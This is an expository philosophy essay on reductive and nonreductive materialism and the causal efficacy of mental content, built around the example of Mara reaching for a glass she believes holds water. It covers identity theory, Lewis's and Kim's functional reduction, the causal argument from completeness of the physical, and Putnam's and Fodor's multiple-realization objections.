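# Reductive and nonreductive materialism and the causal efficacy of mental content

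## Materialism, mental content and the causal question

Materialism about the mind is the view that minds are physical, that a person has no soul or other non-physical part, and that thoughts and feelings are nothing over and above what goes on in bodies and their surroundings. Many philosophers prefer the name "physicalism", since physics describes energy and fields as well as matter, but they mostly use the two words interchangeably. Materialists disagree about mental properties, such as the property of believing that it is raining. Reductive materialists hold that these are physical properties, while nonreductive materialists hold that they are distinct from physical properties but wholly dependent on them. The disagreement bears on how thinking can move a body, and on the narrower question of whether a belief or desire causes behaviour because of what it is about.

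An older version of the question concerned souls. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes how an immaterial soul, which can touch nothing, could push a body into motion. Materialists have an easy answer, because they deny that there are such souls and hold that an event in the brain can make an arm go up. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts how a puzzle about properties has replaced the one about souls. A brain event has many properties, and the new puzzle is whether its mental properties, if it has any, play a part in making the arm go up.

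### Mara's belief

Mara sits at a table with a glass of clear liquid in front of her. She wants a drink, believes the glass holds water, and reaches for it. If a friend asked why, she would say that she was thirsty and thought it was water, and the friend would accept that explanation. If she had thought the glass held white vinegar, she would have left it alone.

A physiologist could give another account of the same half second. Light from the glass strikes Mara's retinas, signals pass through the visual areas of her brain to the motor areas, nerves fire, and the muscles of her shoulder and forearm contract. This account covers voltages, chemicals and timing, but not what Mara's belief is about. Both accounts seem true, but it is hard to see how they fit together.

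Philosophers call what a mental state is about its content. The content of Mara's belief is that the glass holds water. Its vehicle is the physical state, presumably in her brain, that carries this content. Printed words also have a vehicle and a content. The letters g-i-f-t mean "present" in English and "poison" in German, so one vehicle can carry two contents. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor took the comparison with language literally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that thinking is computation over representations in the brain, which have a syntax and a meaning much as sentences do. The distinction between content and vehicle does not require Fodor's theory, only that something physical in Mara carries her belief.

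### Types, tokens and events

Believing that the glass holds water is a mental type, which can occur in different people and at different times. Mara's believing it at noon on Tuesday is a token, a single dated occurrence of that type. Loewer (1998), in *Mental causation*, gives the example that your thinking about Vienna and mine belong to one mental type, yet the physical states in our heads may belong to different physical types. A materialist can therefore say that every token mental event is a physical event without saying that every mental type is a physical type. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates token identity with Alice's sneeze, a single event that is both a loud noise and an emission of a virus, even though most loud noises spread no virus.

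Whether Mara's having a belief and her brain's being in a certain state are one event or two depends on what an event is, and philosophers disagree about that. W. V. O. Quine held that events occupying the same region of space and time are the same event. Kroedel (2019), in *Theories of the Mind and Theories of Causation*, objects with the case of a metal sphere that spins while an outside source heats it. On Quine's view, the spinning and the heating are one event. If the sphere has a hat on it, the spinning turns the hat, so the heating must turn the hat too, which sounds wrong. Jaegwon Kim, whose arguments have shaped much of the later debate, distinguished events more finely. He took an event to consist of an object x, a property P and a time t, written [x, P, t], and to occur just in case x has P at t. Events [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are the same only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′. Spinning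 and heating up are different properties, so the sphere undergoes two events.

The question about Mara arises on either count. If her believing and her brain's activity are one event, we can ask which of its properties mattered to the reach. On Kim's count, if the mental property differs from the physical one, there are two events, and we can ask whether the believing had any effect. It is more convenient to speak of one event with several properties, but readers who prefer Kim's count can restate the question in his terms.

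### Causing in virtue of a property

A cause nearly always has properties that play no part in producing its effect. The standard example comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano sings a plea on a very high note, and a glass shatters. The words mean something, but Dretske writes that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The glass would also have shattered if she had sung the same note on a nonsense syllable, but not if she had whispered the plea. The sound broke the glass in virtue of its pitch and loudness. So the fact that a cause has a certain property does not show that the property contributed to the effect.

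Kroedel gives an example in which even the identity of two events does not explain a property's causal relevance. An apple weighs 100 grams and has a temperature of 20 degrees, and a scale under it flashes "100". Suppose we grant Quine that the apple's having that weight and its having that temperature are a single event. Then the temperature event caused the display to flash, but we still have no account of how the apple's being at 20 degrees could have helped cause the flash.

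Which of a cause's properties matter depends on the effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a square paperweight is dropped into soft clay. Its shape explains the outline of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour explains neither. Similarly, the soprano's words may have no effect on the glass but still bring a listener who understands them to tears. The listener's tears raise the same question we first asked about Mara.

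The worry is that Mara's belief causes her reach the way the song breaks the glass, with its meaning playing no part. Traditional epiphenomenalism is the view that mental events cause nothing. In the newer form, which threatens materialists in particular, mental events are causes, but their mental properties have no effect on behaviour.

A property is causally efficacious for an effect when the cause produces the effect in virtue of having that property. It is causally relevant, in a weaker sense, when the effect depends on it or can be explained by it, whether or not the property helps produce the effect. Usage varies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "efficacy" to events and "relevance" to properties. The contrast between producing and explaining is closer to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

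The usual way to test whether an effect depends on a property is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. When someone slips on a banana peel, the fall depends on the peel being slippery but not on its being yellow, since the person would have slipped on a peel of another color. Mara's belief passes this test, as the vinegar example showed. But a property can pass without causing the effect. A fire near a lump of wax gives off heat and smoke, and if there had been no smoke, there would probably have been no fire and so no melting, even though the smoke did not melt the wax. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adds the condition that the property must not merely accompany another property that causes the effect. The fact that Mara would not have reached without her belief doesn't settle whether its content caused her to reach, as the heat caused the melting,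 or only accompanied the cause, as the smoke did.

Whether mental content has causal efficacy also depends heavily on what causation is. Its efficacy is hard to defend if a cause must transfer some physical quantity, such as energy, to its effect, but much easier if a cause need only make a difference, as Kroedel's *Mental Causation* (2019) points out.

### Dependence, identity and the four positions

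Materialists express the dependence of the mental on the physical as supervenience, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Kroedel explains this with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots on a grid. On a three-by-three grid, whether the pattern is symmetrical about its centre depends entirely on where the dots are, so two grids with the same dots cannot differ in symmetry. But grids can share this symmetry and differ in their dots, since a diagonal line of dots is symmetrical about the centre whether it slopes up or down.

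The exact version, strong supervenience, has two parts. Necessarily, anything that has a mental property F at a time also has some physical property G at that time; and, necessarily, anything that has G at a time also has F at that time. "Necessarily" means in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. Some philosophers apply the idea to whole worlds instead of individuals. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, cites Jackson's formula that a world that copies all the physical facts of ours and adds nothing copies everything, including minds. This broader version suits anyone who thinks some mental properties depend on more than the state of a person's body.

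Reductive materialism is the view that each mental property is identical with a physical property. The standard example is that having a headache is the same property as having firing C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, though Kroedel admits that the neurology is doubtful. Nonreductive materialism is the view that each mental property is distinct from every physical property, but that mental properties strongly supervene on physical ones. On this view, an octopus might have a headache without C-fibres, but no creature could have a headache without some physical property that guarantees it.

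Property dualists agree with nonreductive materialists that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, but deny that the physical facts guarantee the mental ones. In their view, laws of nature at most connect the two. Eliminativists deny that properties such as believing and wanting exist.

| Position | Are mental properties identical with physical properties? | Does the mental depend on the physical with necessity? |
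|---|---|---|
| Reductive materialism | Yes | Yes |
| Nonreductive materialism | No | Yes |
| Property dualism | No | No, at most by law of nature |
| Eliminativism | There are none to identify | There are none to depend |

The two questions come from Bennett, who thinks the one about necessity matters more and so places nonreductive materialism closer to reductive materialism than to dualism. She suspects that the distinction between the two materialisms is not very deep. Kim, in a 2005 passage that Bennett quotes, instead treated necessary supervenience as a reductionist view, which leaves "nonreductive physicalism" as a name for something Bennett would call property dualism. This difference matters for arguments against nonreductive materialism, because an argument that works against the position under one definition may fail under the other.

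One could be a reductive materialist about some mental properties, such as headaches, and a nonreductive materialist about others, such as beliefs. One's view of beliefs and desires is the one that matters for Mara's reach.

### What hangs on the answer

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, winking at someone is an action, rather than a mere movement like blinking, because an intention causes the wink. Likewise, if a spasm made Mara's arm shoot out and knock the glass over, she would not have reached for anything.

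Judgments of responsibility depend on content in particular. Suppose the glass belongs to Mara's brother. We excuse her for taking his drink if she believed it was her own and blame her if she believed it was his, even though her arm may have moved in exactly the same way. This practice would be odd if her belief had no bearing on what she did. She would then be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, little more than a passive observer of her own body.

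Psychology and economics also explain behaviour by what people believe. An economist who explains a swing in the market by traders' beliefs about next month's oil price means that the traders sold because of what they expected. Dretske thought this point so basic that any theory on which meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this 1989 remark and disputes it with the example of a man who is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. When he later explains why he posted it, he mentions that he was on his way to his friend. This makes sense of his action, although his wife's request prompted it.

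The story shows that a good explanation can cite more than the reasons that moved someone, but not that the reasons that moved him weren't causes. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that without causes we cannot tell a reason someone merely has from the reason she acts on. Mara may know that drinking more water would please her doctor and still be reaching only because she is thirsty. It is hard to say what "only because" adds here except that the thirst moved her and the thought of the doctor did not.

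Experiments may not settle the matter. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, concluded from laboratory evidence that nonconscious processes cause the actions we attribute to conscious willing. Even if he is right, Mara's belief about the water might guide her hand without her attending to it. And a perfect record of her brain activity would not show which properties of that activity mattered, or whether being about water was one of them.

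### Two threats to content

One reason for doubt concerns the realizer of Mara's belief, the physical property in virtue of which she has the belief on this occasion. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) asks what role is left for a desire if there is a neurophysiological explanation of why an arm moved. This is the exclusion problem. If a physical cause is enough for the movement, a distinct mental property seems to have nothing to contribute.

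A different doubt concerns where content comes from. Dretske's *Mental Causation* (1999) sets out a conflict between two plausible claims. One is that meaning is extrinsic, which means it depends on how a thing is related to other things. The other is that causality is intrinsic. Mara's belief may be about water partly because of her past dealings with taps and lakes. If so, it has broad content, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history, yet only the nerve signals reach her muscles.

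Loewer lists both features among those that make mental properties look causally irrelevant, and Kistler, in *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, rightly treats them as independent problems. If believing that the glass holds water is identical with a physical property, there is no second property for the realizer to exclude. But if that physical property includes a relation to the water in taps and lakes, we still need to explain how that relation could help cause an arm to rise. And even if content were wholly inside Mara's head, it could still be distinct from the neural property that realizes it, and so still seem causally redundant.

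## Reductive materialism and how identity makes content a cause

Suppose that believing that the glass holds water is identical with some neural property, N. Then whatever Mara's brain event causes in virtue of having N, it causes in virtue of being that belief. N cannot exclude the belief from causing her reach, because having N and being that belief are the same property. Philosophers have argued for such identities in three main ways, which differ over what sort of thing a belief is.

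### Sensations as brain processes

The modern identity theory began with sensations. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place distinguished two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we have to look to find out whether "his table is an old packing case" is true. Place thought that investigation might show in the same way that consciousness is a process in the brain. This is compatible with people describing their aches while knowing nothing about brains, just as they talked about clouds before anyone knew that clouds are masses of water droplets.

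A perfect correlation between consciousness and brain processes would not establish that they are identical. The tides change with the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. Place asked instead whether the scientific account directly explains the ordinary observation. The motion of electric charges through the air explains why people see a flash, so we conclude that lightning is nothing but that motion. If brain processes explained what people report about their experiences, we could draw the same conclusion about consciousness.

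Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, argued that sensations are identical with brain processes in the strict sense in which 7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5. He distinguished identity from correlation, which holds between two different things, such as footprints and a burglar. His main reason for accepting the identity was simplicity. A dualist needs special laws connecting single sensations with arrangements of billions of neurons, and these would be unlike any other basic laws in science. Smart conceded that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism. He compared the choice to the one between ordinary geology and the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that the earth began about 4000 BC with the fossils already in its rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves an enormous number of facts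 unexplained.

Neither paper applied the identity theory to beliefs. Place thought that believing and wanting were dispositions to behave, and later compared them to the horsepower of a car. On his view, Mara's sensation of thirst is a brain process, but her belief is a disposition to do things such as drink from the glass if thirsty or say "water" if asked. Smart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, recounts how the Australian philosopher David Armstrong extended the theory to beliefs and desires in 1968 and how Smart came to agree. Smart illustrates the extended theory with a robot aeroplane that finds its way from Melbourne to Sydney. Its designer gives it an electronic map, which serves as its belief, and an instruction to go to Sydney, which serves as its desire. When wind blows the plane off course, these inner states bring it back. On the extended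 theory, Mara's belief is a state of her brain, and the type identity theorist says that believing that the glass holds water is the property N.

### The state that plays the role

A disposition is a poor candidate for the cause of Mara's reach. If her belief were only a tendency to reach for the glass when thirsty, citing it would do little more than restate what we wanted to explain. David Lewis, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), proposed that we treat such a disposition as an inner state and identify it by its typical causes and effects. This makes it a real state that can cause behaviour. It also allows a totally paralysed person to have beliefs that never show.

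Lewis's model was a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically produces and that typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. We can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. When we take it apart, we find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that this alignment lets the lock open. The alignment is therefore the state of being unlocked, at least for locks of this kind.

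The 1966 paper was about experiences, but Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, gives the argument for mental states generally. Applied to Mara, it runs as follows:

1. Believing that the glass holds water is the state that plays a certain causal role. For example, seeing someone fill the glass from a tap typically produces it, and together with a desire to drink it typically leads to reaching.
2. In human beings, the neural state N plays that role.
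3. Therefore, in human beings, believing that the glass holds water is N.

The first premise comes from folk psychology, the everyday understanding of people that most of us can use but could not write down. Neuroscience must establish the second. Armstrong arrived at the same argument independently, so it is usually named after both philosophers.

The role in the first premise involves a desire, and a definition of that desire would have to mention beliefs. Lewis avoids this circularity by defining all these states together, as the ones that jointly fit the pattern of causes and effects that folk psychology describes.

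He also doubts that Mara's brain must contain a separate item for each thing she believes. Her beliefs may be more like a map. No piece of a city map shows only that one suburb lies east of another. If her mind works like this, a whole system of beliefs and desires causes her to reach, and "because she thinks it is water" means that this system represents the glass as holding water, among much else. Lewis thinks that the system gets its content from its typical causal role. Roughly, its content is the beliefs and desires that would make the best sense of the behaviour it tends to cause.

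### Kim's functional reduction

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, also starts from causal roles, but offers a general account of what it takes to reduce a property. An older account, by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, required laws linking each mental property with a physical one. Kim objects that dualists can accept such laws. An epiphenomenalist, for example, can agree that a certain brain state always accompanies pain and still deny that the state is pain.

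Kim's reduction has three steps. The first defines the mental property as a functional property, the property of being in some state that plays a specified causal role. The second discovers the realizer, which is the state that plays that role in the creature in question. The third explains how the realizer plays the role. For Mara's belief, we would have to show how light from the glass produces N, and how N and the neural state that realizes her desire together send signals to her shoulder.

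This explains why someone with the realizer has the mental property. Kim gives the example of Jones, whose C-fibres are firing. Suppose that tissue damage causes this firing in humans and that the firing causes winces and groans. If being in pain is by definition being in a state with those causes and effects, it follows that Jones is in pain, without any extra law connecting C-fibres with pain.

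Mara's belief also inherits the causal powers of its realizer. If she has the belief in virtue of having N, her believing on this occasion is nothing more than her having N, so this instance of the belief can cause whatever the instance of N can cause. Something that merely accompanied N, as the smoke accompanied the heat that melted the wax, would not inherit N's causal powers.

Kim allows that different species, or one person at different times, may have different realizers for the same mental property, so he expects many local reductions instead of one general reduction. It is less clear what he thinks the mental property itself is. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) contrasts his view with hard-core functionalism, which treats the mental property as a second-order property, over and above the physical properties that play the functional role. Kevin Morris, in Horgan and McLaughlin's collection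 *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2022), reads Kim as denying any such further property. On this reading, functional words pick out physical properties by what those properties do.

### The causal argument for materialism

Lewis's 1966 paper also contains an argument that materialists have since made central. Experiences by definition have effects on behaviour, and physics can in principle explain all physical events, so nothing non-physical could have the effects that make something an experience. Saad (2024), in *Grounding Causal Closure or Something Near Enough*, discusses several versions of this causal argument. A standard one has three premises:

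1. Every mental event causes some physical event.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. There is no systematic overdetermination of physical effects by physical and non-physical causes.
4. Therefore, every mental event is a physical event.

The second premise is the completeness of the physical. The third concerns overdetermination, in which an effect has two separate sufficient causes. In Morris's example, two shots from a firing squad hit the victim at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him.

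Suppose that Mara's belief helps to make her arm rise. By completeness, her arm's rising has a sufficient physical cause, presumably in her brain and nerves. If her belief were a non-physical event, it would be a second cause in addition to that sufficient one, and the same would be true whenever anyone did something on purpose. It is hard to believe that such a coincidence happens every time. The materialist concludes that her belief is among the physical causes.

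The first premise covers every mental event because a weaker premise would not support the conclusion. As Saad points out, if we know only that some mental events have physical effects, we can conclude only that those events are physical. Others, perhaps idle daydreams, might not be. Alternatively, one could keep the weaker premise and add the plausible premise that if some mental events are physical, they all are.

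The argument also does not establish reductive materialism by itself. Saad counts events as physical if physical events realize them, so a nonreductive materialist can accept the conclusion. Kim uses similar premises against nonreductive materialists as well, but this requires the further claim that a mental property and its realizer compete to cause the same effect.

### Is the physical complete?

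Some philosophers defend completeness by appeal to the conservation of energy. They argue that if a soul pushed on Mara's brain, energy would appear there from nowhere, which the conservation laws forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons why this argument is harder to defend than it looks. The laws require energy to be conserved, whatever kinds of energy there are, and W. D. Hart has defended a dualism in which psychic energy obeys them too. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might only redistribute the energy already in the brain. In 1981, Averill and Keating argued that none of the candidate conservation laws was both confirmed by physicists and incompatible with interaction with a soul.

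The other argument appeals to the record of science. Physicists have found the causes of many kinds of physical event without needing to posit a distinctively mental force. Their account has gaps, but nothing suggests that a mental force will fill them. Materialists make the same case from neurophysiology. When physiologists trace a movement like Mara's back from the muscles through the nerves, they find further electrical and chemical events, and no point at which a signal needs a non-physical cause.

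This second argument seems much better, because it rests on what investigators found where they looked and not on how we interpret a law. It is still an induction, since nobody has followed every cause of a deliberate action through a living brain, and a small influence spread over billions of cells would be easy to miss. Some writers think that science already gives grounds for doubt. Hendry finds signs in chemistry that wholes affect their parts in ways that the physics of the parts does not settle, and Stapp argues that modern physics leaves causal gaps that minds fill. Lynne Rudder Baker argues instead that if completeness conflicts with our practice of explaining actions by beliefs, we should give up completeness, because the practice is better established than any abstract principle. But reductionists see no conflict, because they think the belief is one of the physical causes.

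A more recent objection, which Saad takes from Tiehen, is that even if the physical is complete, this may be only because there are no non-physical minds. Tiehen illustrates the objection with an argument against unicorns. Every physical effect has a cause that does not involve a unicorn. Unicorns would have physical effects, such as hoofprints, and unicorns don't overdetermine anything. So there are no unicorns. The argument is sound, but it doesn't reveal any causal difficulty in the idea of a unicorn. If there were unicorns, they would cause some hoofprints, and the first premise would be false. To show that dualism has a causal problem, materialists need a ground for completeness that would have held even if dualism had been true.

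Tiehen argues that an independent ground for completeness would create a new problem. Materialism already explains why the physical is complete, since it leaves nothing non-physical to interfere. An independent ground would explain completeness a second time, which looks like the kind of redundancy that the causal argument forbids. Tiehen, a materialist, gives up the causal argument for this reason. Saad, a dualist, tries to repair it by replacing completeness with the weaker principle that every physical event that is causally influenced at all has some physical influence on it. This would be true even if people had souls, because the distribution of matter affects exactly where and when anything in space happens. Saad sees no problem with this weaker principle having two explanations.

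The weaker principle must be combined with stronger assumptions. Saad assumes that every mental event is sufficient for some physical event, and that a physical event with a sufficient cause has no other influences distinct from that cause. Mara's belief is not sufficient for her reach, which also requires a working arm. Saad replies that the belief might be sufficient for some immediate effect in a tiny region of her brain, or for giving such an effect a certain probability. This is possible, but it is further from what physiologists have observed than the completeness principle is.

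Whether the repair works may not matter much for Mara's belief. The unicorn argument has a true conclusion, even though it fails to show what would be wrong with unicorns. Similarly, if physiology gives us good reason to think the physical is complete, and we are sure that beliefs move people's arms, we have good reason to think beliefs are physical. Tiehen's dilemma threatens the stronger claim that a non-physical belief could not have moved Mara's arm.

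### Beliefs reduce, feelings do not

Kim concludes that a mental property can have effects only if it is functionally reducible. He also concludes that beliefs and desires are functionally reducible but that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are not. One of his reasons is that two people might have inverted experiences of colour. When both look at the same object, one might have the sensation you have when you see red and the other the sensation you have when you see green, yet both would sort, name and react to colours in exactly the same way. If this is possible, the causal role of a colour experience does not include how it feels.

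Mara's thirst then has two parts. As a desire, it is a state that lack of water produces and that makes her seek a drink, so it can be a cause. But the particular dry feeling in her throat has no effects of its own. However, according to the summary of Kim's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* by its publisher, Princeton University Press, similarities and differences among qualia are reducible because they show up in behaviour. Mara can tell thirst from hunger and act accordingly. Kim cannot reduce the intrinsic character of either feeling, so he accepts that materialism is not quite true, hence the "near enough" in his title.

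Melnyk, reviewing the book in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, finds the case for reducing beliefs rather thin. It rests on the claim that we could not coherently deny beliefs to a creature that functioned and behaved exactly like us. Melnyk mentions two thought experiments that seem to contradict this. Christopher Peacocke described a body that Martians operate from a distance, and Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a huge list. Kim could answer that neither works internally as a person does, so they show only that behaviour is not enough for belief. But he would then need to say how much inner organization a belief requires, which makes the first step of the reduction harder to complete.

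Melnyk also questions Kim's verdict on feelings. Our ability to imagine inverted colours shows at most that no definition links the feeling with a causal role. It does not show that the feeling and a functional property are distinct, just as our ability to imagine water without hydrogen does not show that water is not H2O. Scientists might discover such an identity without a definition. Kim would have to reply that no evidence could support it, and that reply depends on his view of what identities can explain.

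### Does identity explain how content causes?

A physiologist could describe N completely and predict that Mara's arm will rise without using the word "water". Adding that N is the belief that the glass holds water changes none of the predictions. A critic may conclude that the neural property does all the causing, and that the reductionist has only given it a second name, dropping the subject of content without explaining what content does.

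One of Kim's claims seems to support the critic. According to Melnyk, Kim holds that identities are only "rewrite rules", which let us restate a finished explanation in other words but play no part in explaining. Kim is objecting to the argument that we should accept mind-brain identities because of what they explain. Melnyk answers that an identity can still improve an explanation by reducing the number of assumptions it needs. This may be a reason to believe that Mara's belief is N, but it does not explain what the belief's content contributes to her reach.

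A reductionist can agree that identity adds no new cause and reply that none was missing. Lewis's bicycle lock opens because it is unlocked. The alignment of its slots is the mechanical cause, but no one infers that being unlocked was irrelevant. Asking what being unlocked contributed beyond the alignment makes sense only if they are two states. Similarly, the critic's complaint that N, rather than content, is the cause makes sense only if N and the belief are two properties.

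The pitch and meaning of the soprano's song really are different properties, since she could have sung a nonsense syllable on the same note. If someone could have N while believing that the glass held vinegar, N would likewise be a different property from Mara's belief. Reductionists therefore need a reason to think that no one could have one without the other, and merely stating that the two are identical doesn't provide it. The role theories at least explain why N is this belief and not another. A state that typically made thirsty people leave the glass alone would not play the right role, so it would not be the belief that the glass holds water. On this account, N's place in a pattern of causes and effects both gives it its content and helps to explain the reach. But if the role also has to include Mara's past dealings with water, nothing in her brain alone will guarantee that N plays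 that role.

Even when the role lies entirely inside her, N could have played a different one, since the same kind of neural activity might do something else in a differently wired brain. Lewis accepts this. He thinks that "the belief that the glass holds water" names whatever state plays the role, which in human beings happens to be N. All believers, however their brains work, share the property of being in some state that plays the role, but Lewis denies that this property causes anything. He says that would be as absurd as claiming that some fried meat cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when the frying alone cooked it.

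So the state that moves Mara's arm is N, and N is a belief about water because of its role. The critic can still ask whether N moved her arm because of that role. Melnyk similarly asks Kim how having a functional definition makes a mental property matter if each of its instances is an instance of a physical property but the properties themselves differ. Kim replies that the mental kind is "causally heterogeneous" rather than powerless, because its instances have the various powers of their various realizers. Melnyk finds this too unclear to assess. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block argues more broadly that the approach Armstrong, Lewis and Kim share neglects what grounds the mind, that is, the physical or functional facts in virtue of which a creature has one.

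The reductionist's best answer is that particular states always do the causing. Mara's believing on Tuesday was her having neural property N, and N moved her arm. If her brother reached for the glass on Wednesday, his believing may have been his having some other neural property, which moved his arm. When we say that each of them reached because of a belief that the glass held water, we name the state that caused each action and say how it is connected with taps, thirst and drinking. That is enough to make Mara's belief a cause of what she did. But unless the two neural states are alike, a reductionist of this kind has to give up the natural idea that she and her brother reached for the glass because of a property they shared.

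## Multiple realization as an objection to reduction

If Mara and her brother share a belief but have different neural properties, the belief they share cannot be identical with either property. Hilary Putnam based the best-known objection to reductive materialism on this idea in his 1967 paper "Psychological Predicates", later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argues that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether it has the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Identity theorists make the same kind of claim about every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical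 states.

For Mara's belief, the argument runs as follows:

1. If believing that the glass holds water is identical with the neural property N, then nothing can have the belief without having N.
2. Some creatures have the belief, or could have it, without having N, because a different physical property realizes it in them.
3. Therefore, believing that the glass holds water is not identical with N.
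4. The same reasoning applies to any other single physical property that might realize the belief.

Philosophers call the situation in the second premise multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical version of the idea, in which a single nervous system realizes the same mental kind in different ways at different times. If that version is right, Mara's belief today and the same belief ten years ago might have different realizers.

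The argument is valid, so a reductionist has to dispute the second premise or identify the belief with something other than N. Putnam offered the premise as an empirical hypothesis and admitted that it could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, but have almost the same structure. Pain may likewise have evolved to have the same physical basis in every creature that feels it. Later writers often treated the premise as a conceptual truth instead, because they thought our idea of a belief places no limits on what a believer is made of. Biological findings could not then refute the premise, but this defense only works for those who already accept such an account of belief.

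### A property that many things can realize

Putnam's alternative was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled organisms on abstract machines whose states we specify only by what leads to what. A turnstile is a simple example:

| State | If someone inserts a coin | If someone pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goes into state B | Holds firm and stays in A |
| B | Returns the coin and stays in B | Turns and goes into state A |

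The table defines state B only by its connections with coins, pushes and state A, so an engineer could build a turnstile with such a state in many ways, for example with springs or with circuits. A table for an organism would be much larger, with sensory signals as inputs, movements as outputs, and probabilities in place of certainties. Putnam suggested that an organism described by the right kind of table is in pain when it receives certain inputs, roughly the signals of bodily damage that it strongly prefers not to receive.

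If believing that the glass holds water is also a functional property, it is defined by a causal role and not by what fills that role. Mara then has it in virtue of having N, and a Martian with no neurons could have it in virtue of something else. Putnam thought the way we recognize mental states supports this view. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek drink and to stop when it had drunk enough. So we can expect thirsty animals to resemble one another in how their states are organized, but we have much less reason to expect them to share the same chemistry. He also noted that a soul could satisfy a machine table as well as a brain could, so a materialist functionalist has to add that the realizers are all physical.

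### Laws that cut across physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from properties to laws. His title refers to the sciences other than physics, such as geology, economics and psychology. Suppose it is a law of psychology that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. S₁ might be wanting a drink while believing that the glass in front of one holds water, and S₂ might be reaching for the glass. To reduce this law to physics in the traditional way, we need three more laws:

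- S₁ ↔ P₁
- S₂ ↔ P₂
- P₁ → P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are physical kinds, which for Fodor means properties that figure in the laws of physics. The two-way arrows express bridge laws, the linking laws that Nagel's account of reduction required. If the bridge laws and the physical law hold, the psychological law follows from them.

Fodor doubted that such bridge laws exist, and his main example came from economics. Under Gresham's law, bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they trust least and hoard the rest. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signatures on cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if all of them belonged to one physical kind. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible monetary system. Fodor thought that psychology was probably in the same position,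 since nervous systems may achieve one psychological end by many neurological means, and automata might have a psychology without neurons.

So Fodor replaced the bridge laws with looser statements. Anything that is S₁ is P₁, P₂, or one of a long list of other physical kinds, and a separate physical law leads from each kind on the list to some realizer of S₂. These laws explain how each creature comes to reach for its glass. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober separates two reductionist claims: that physics can explain every single occurrence that a special science can explain, and that it can explain every law of the special sciences. Fodor does not dispute the claim about single occurrences. He holds that every event the sciences describe is a physical event, and that reduction aims to find the mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special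 sciences.

His picture also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. Suppose that in some rare chemical condition of Mara's brain, the state that realizes her desire and belief sends no signal to her arm. She would then be an exception to the psychological law, even though her brain still obeys the laws of physics.

Fodor argued that the whole list need not have a law even if each item on it has its own. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat. But it does not seem to be a further law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat, even though the statement is true. However, Fodor explained kinds as whatever figures in laws and had no independent account of laws. He admitted that he could not break this circle.

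### Identities for one kind of creature

Lewis thought Putnam had refuted a view no sensible identity theorist held. In a 1969 review, he compared "pain" to "the winning number" in a lottery. The winning number changes from week to week, but no one concludes from this that it isn't a number. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in people and another in octopuses. The same might be true of Mara's belief, since Lewis had always restricted the conclusion of his own argument to human beings.

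Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gave the restriction a general form. For each mental property M and each type of physical structure T, there is a physical property P such that, by law, things of type T have M when and only when they have P. Kim included "only when" because anyone who built a system with a psychology would have to control both when its mental states occurred and when they did not. With these laws, we can derive human psychology from human neurology, and Martian psychology from its Martian counterpart. Kim called this local reduction, and argued that multiple realization supports it, since a psychology with several physical bases ought to have several physical explanations.

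It is unclear how local a reduction must be, because brains differ from person to person and change with age and injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists would not look for the neural basis of human abilities if they did not expect people to be much alike, and that if people turned out to differ greatly, the types would be narrower but each person's psychology would still reduce to her own neurology. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, observes that the restriction might shrink to "Ned-pain-now". An identity that held only for one person at one time would tell us nothing about anyone else.

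Block had earlier asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Kim thinks a functionalist can only answer that both fill the same causal role, and a local reductionist can say that too. But if pain in people is one physical property and pain in dogs is another, it is unclear what property, if any, pain itself is.

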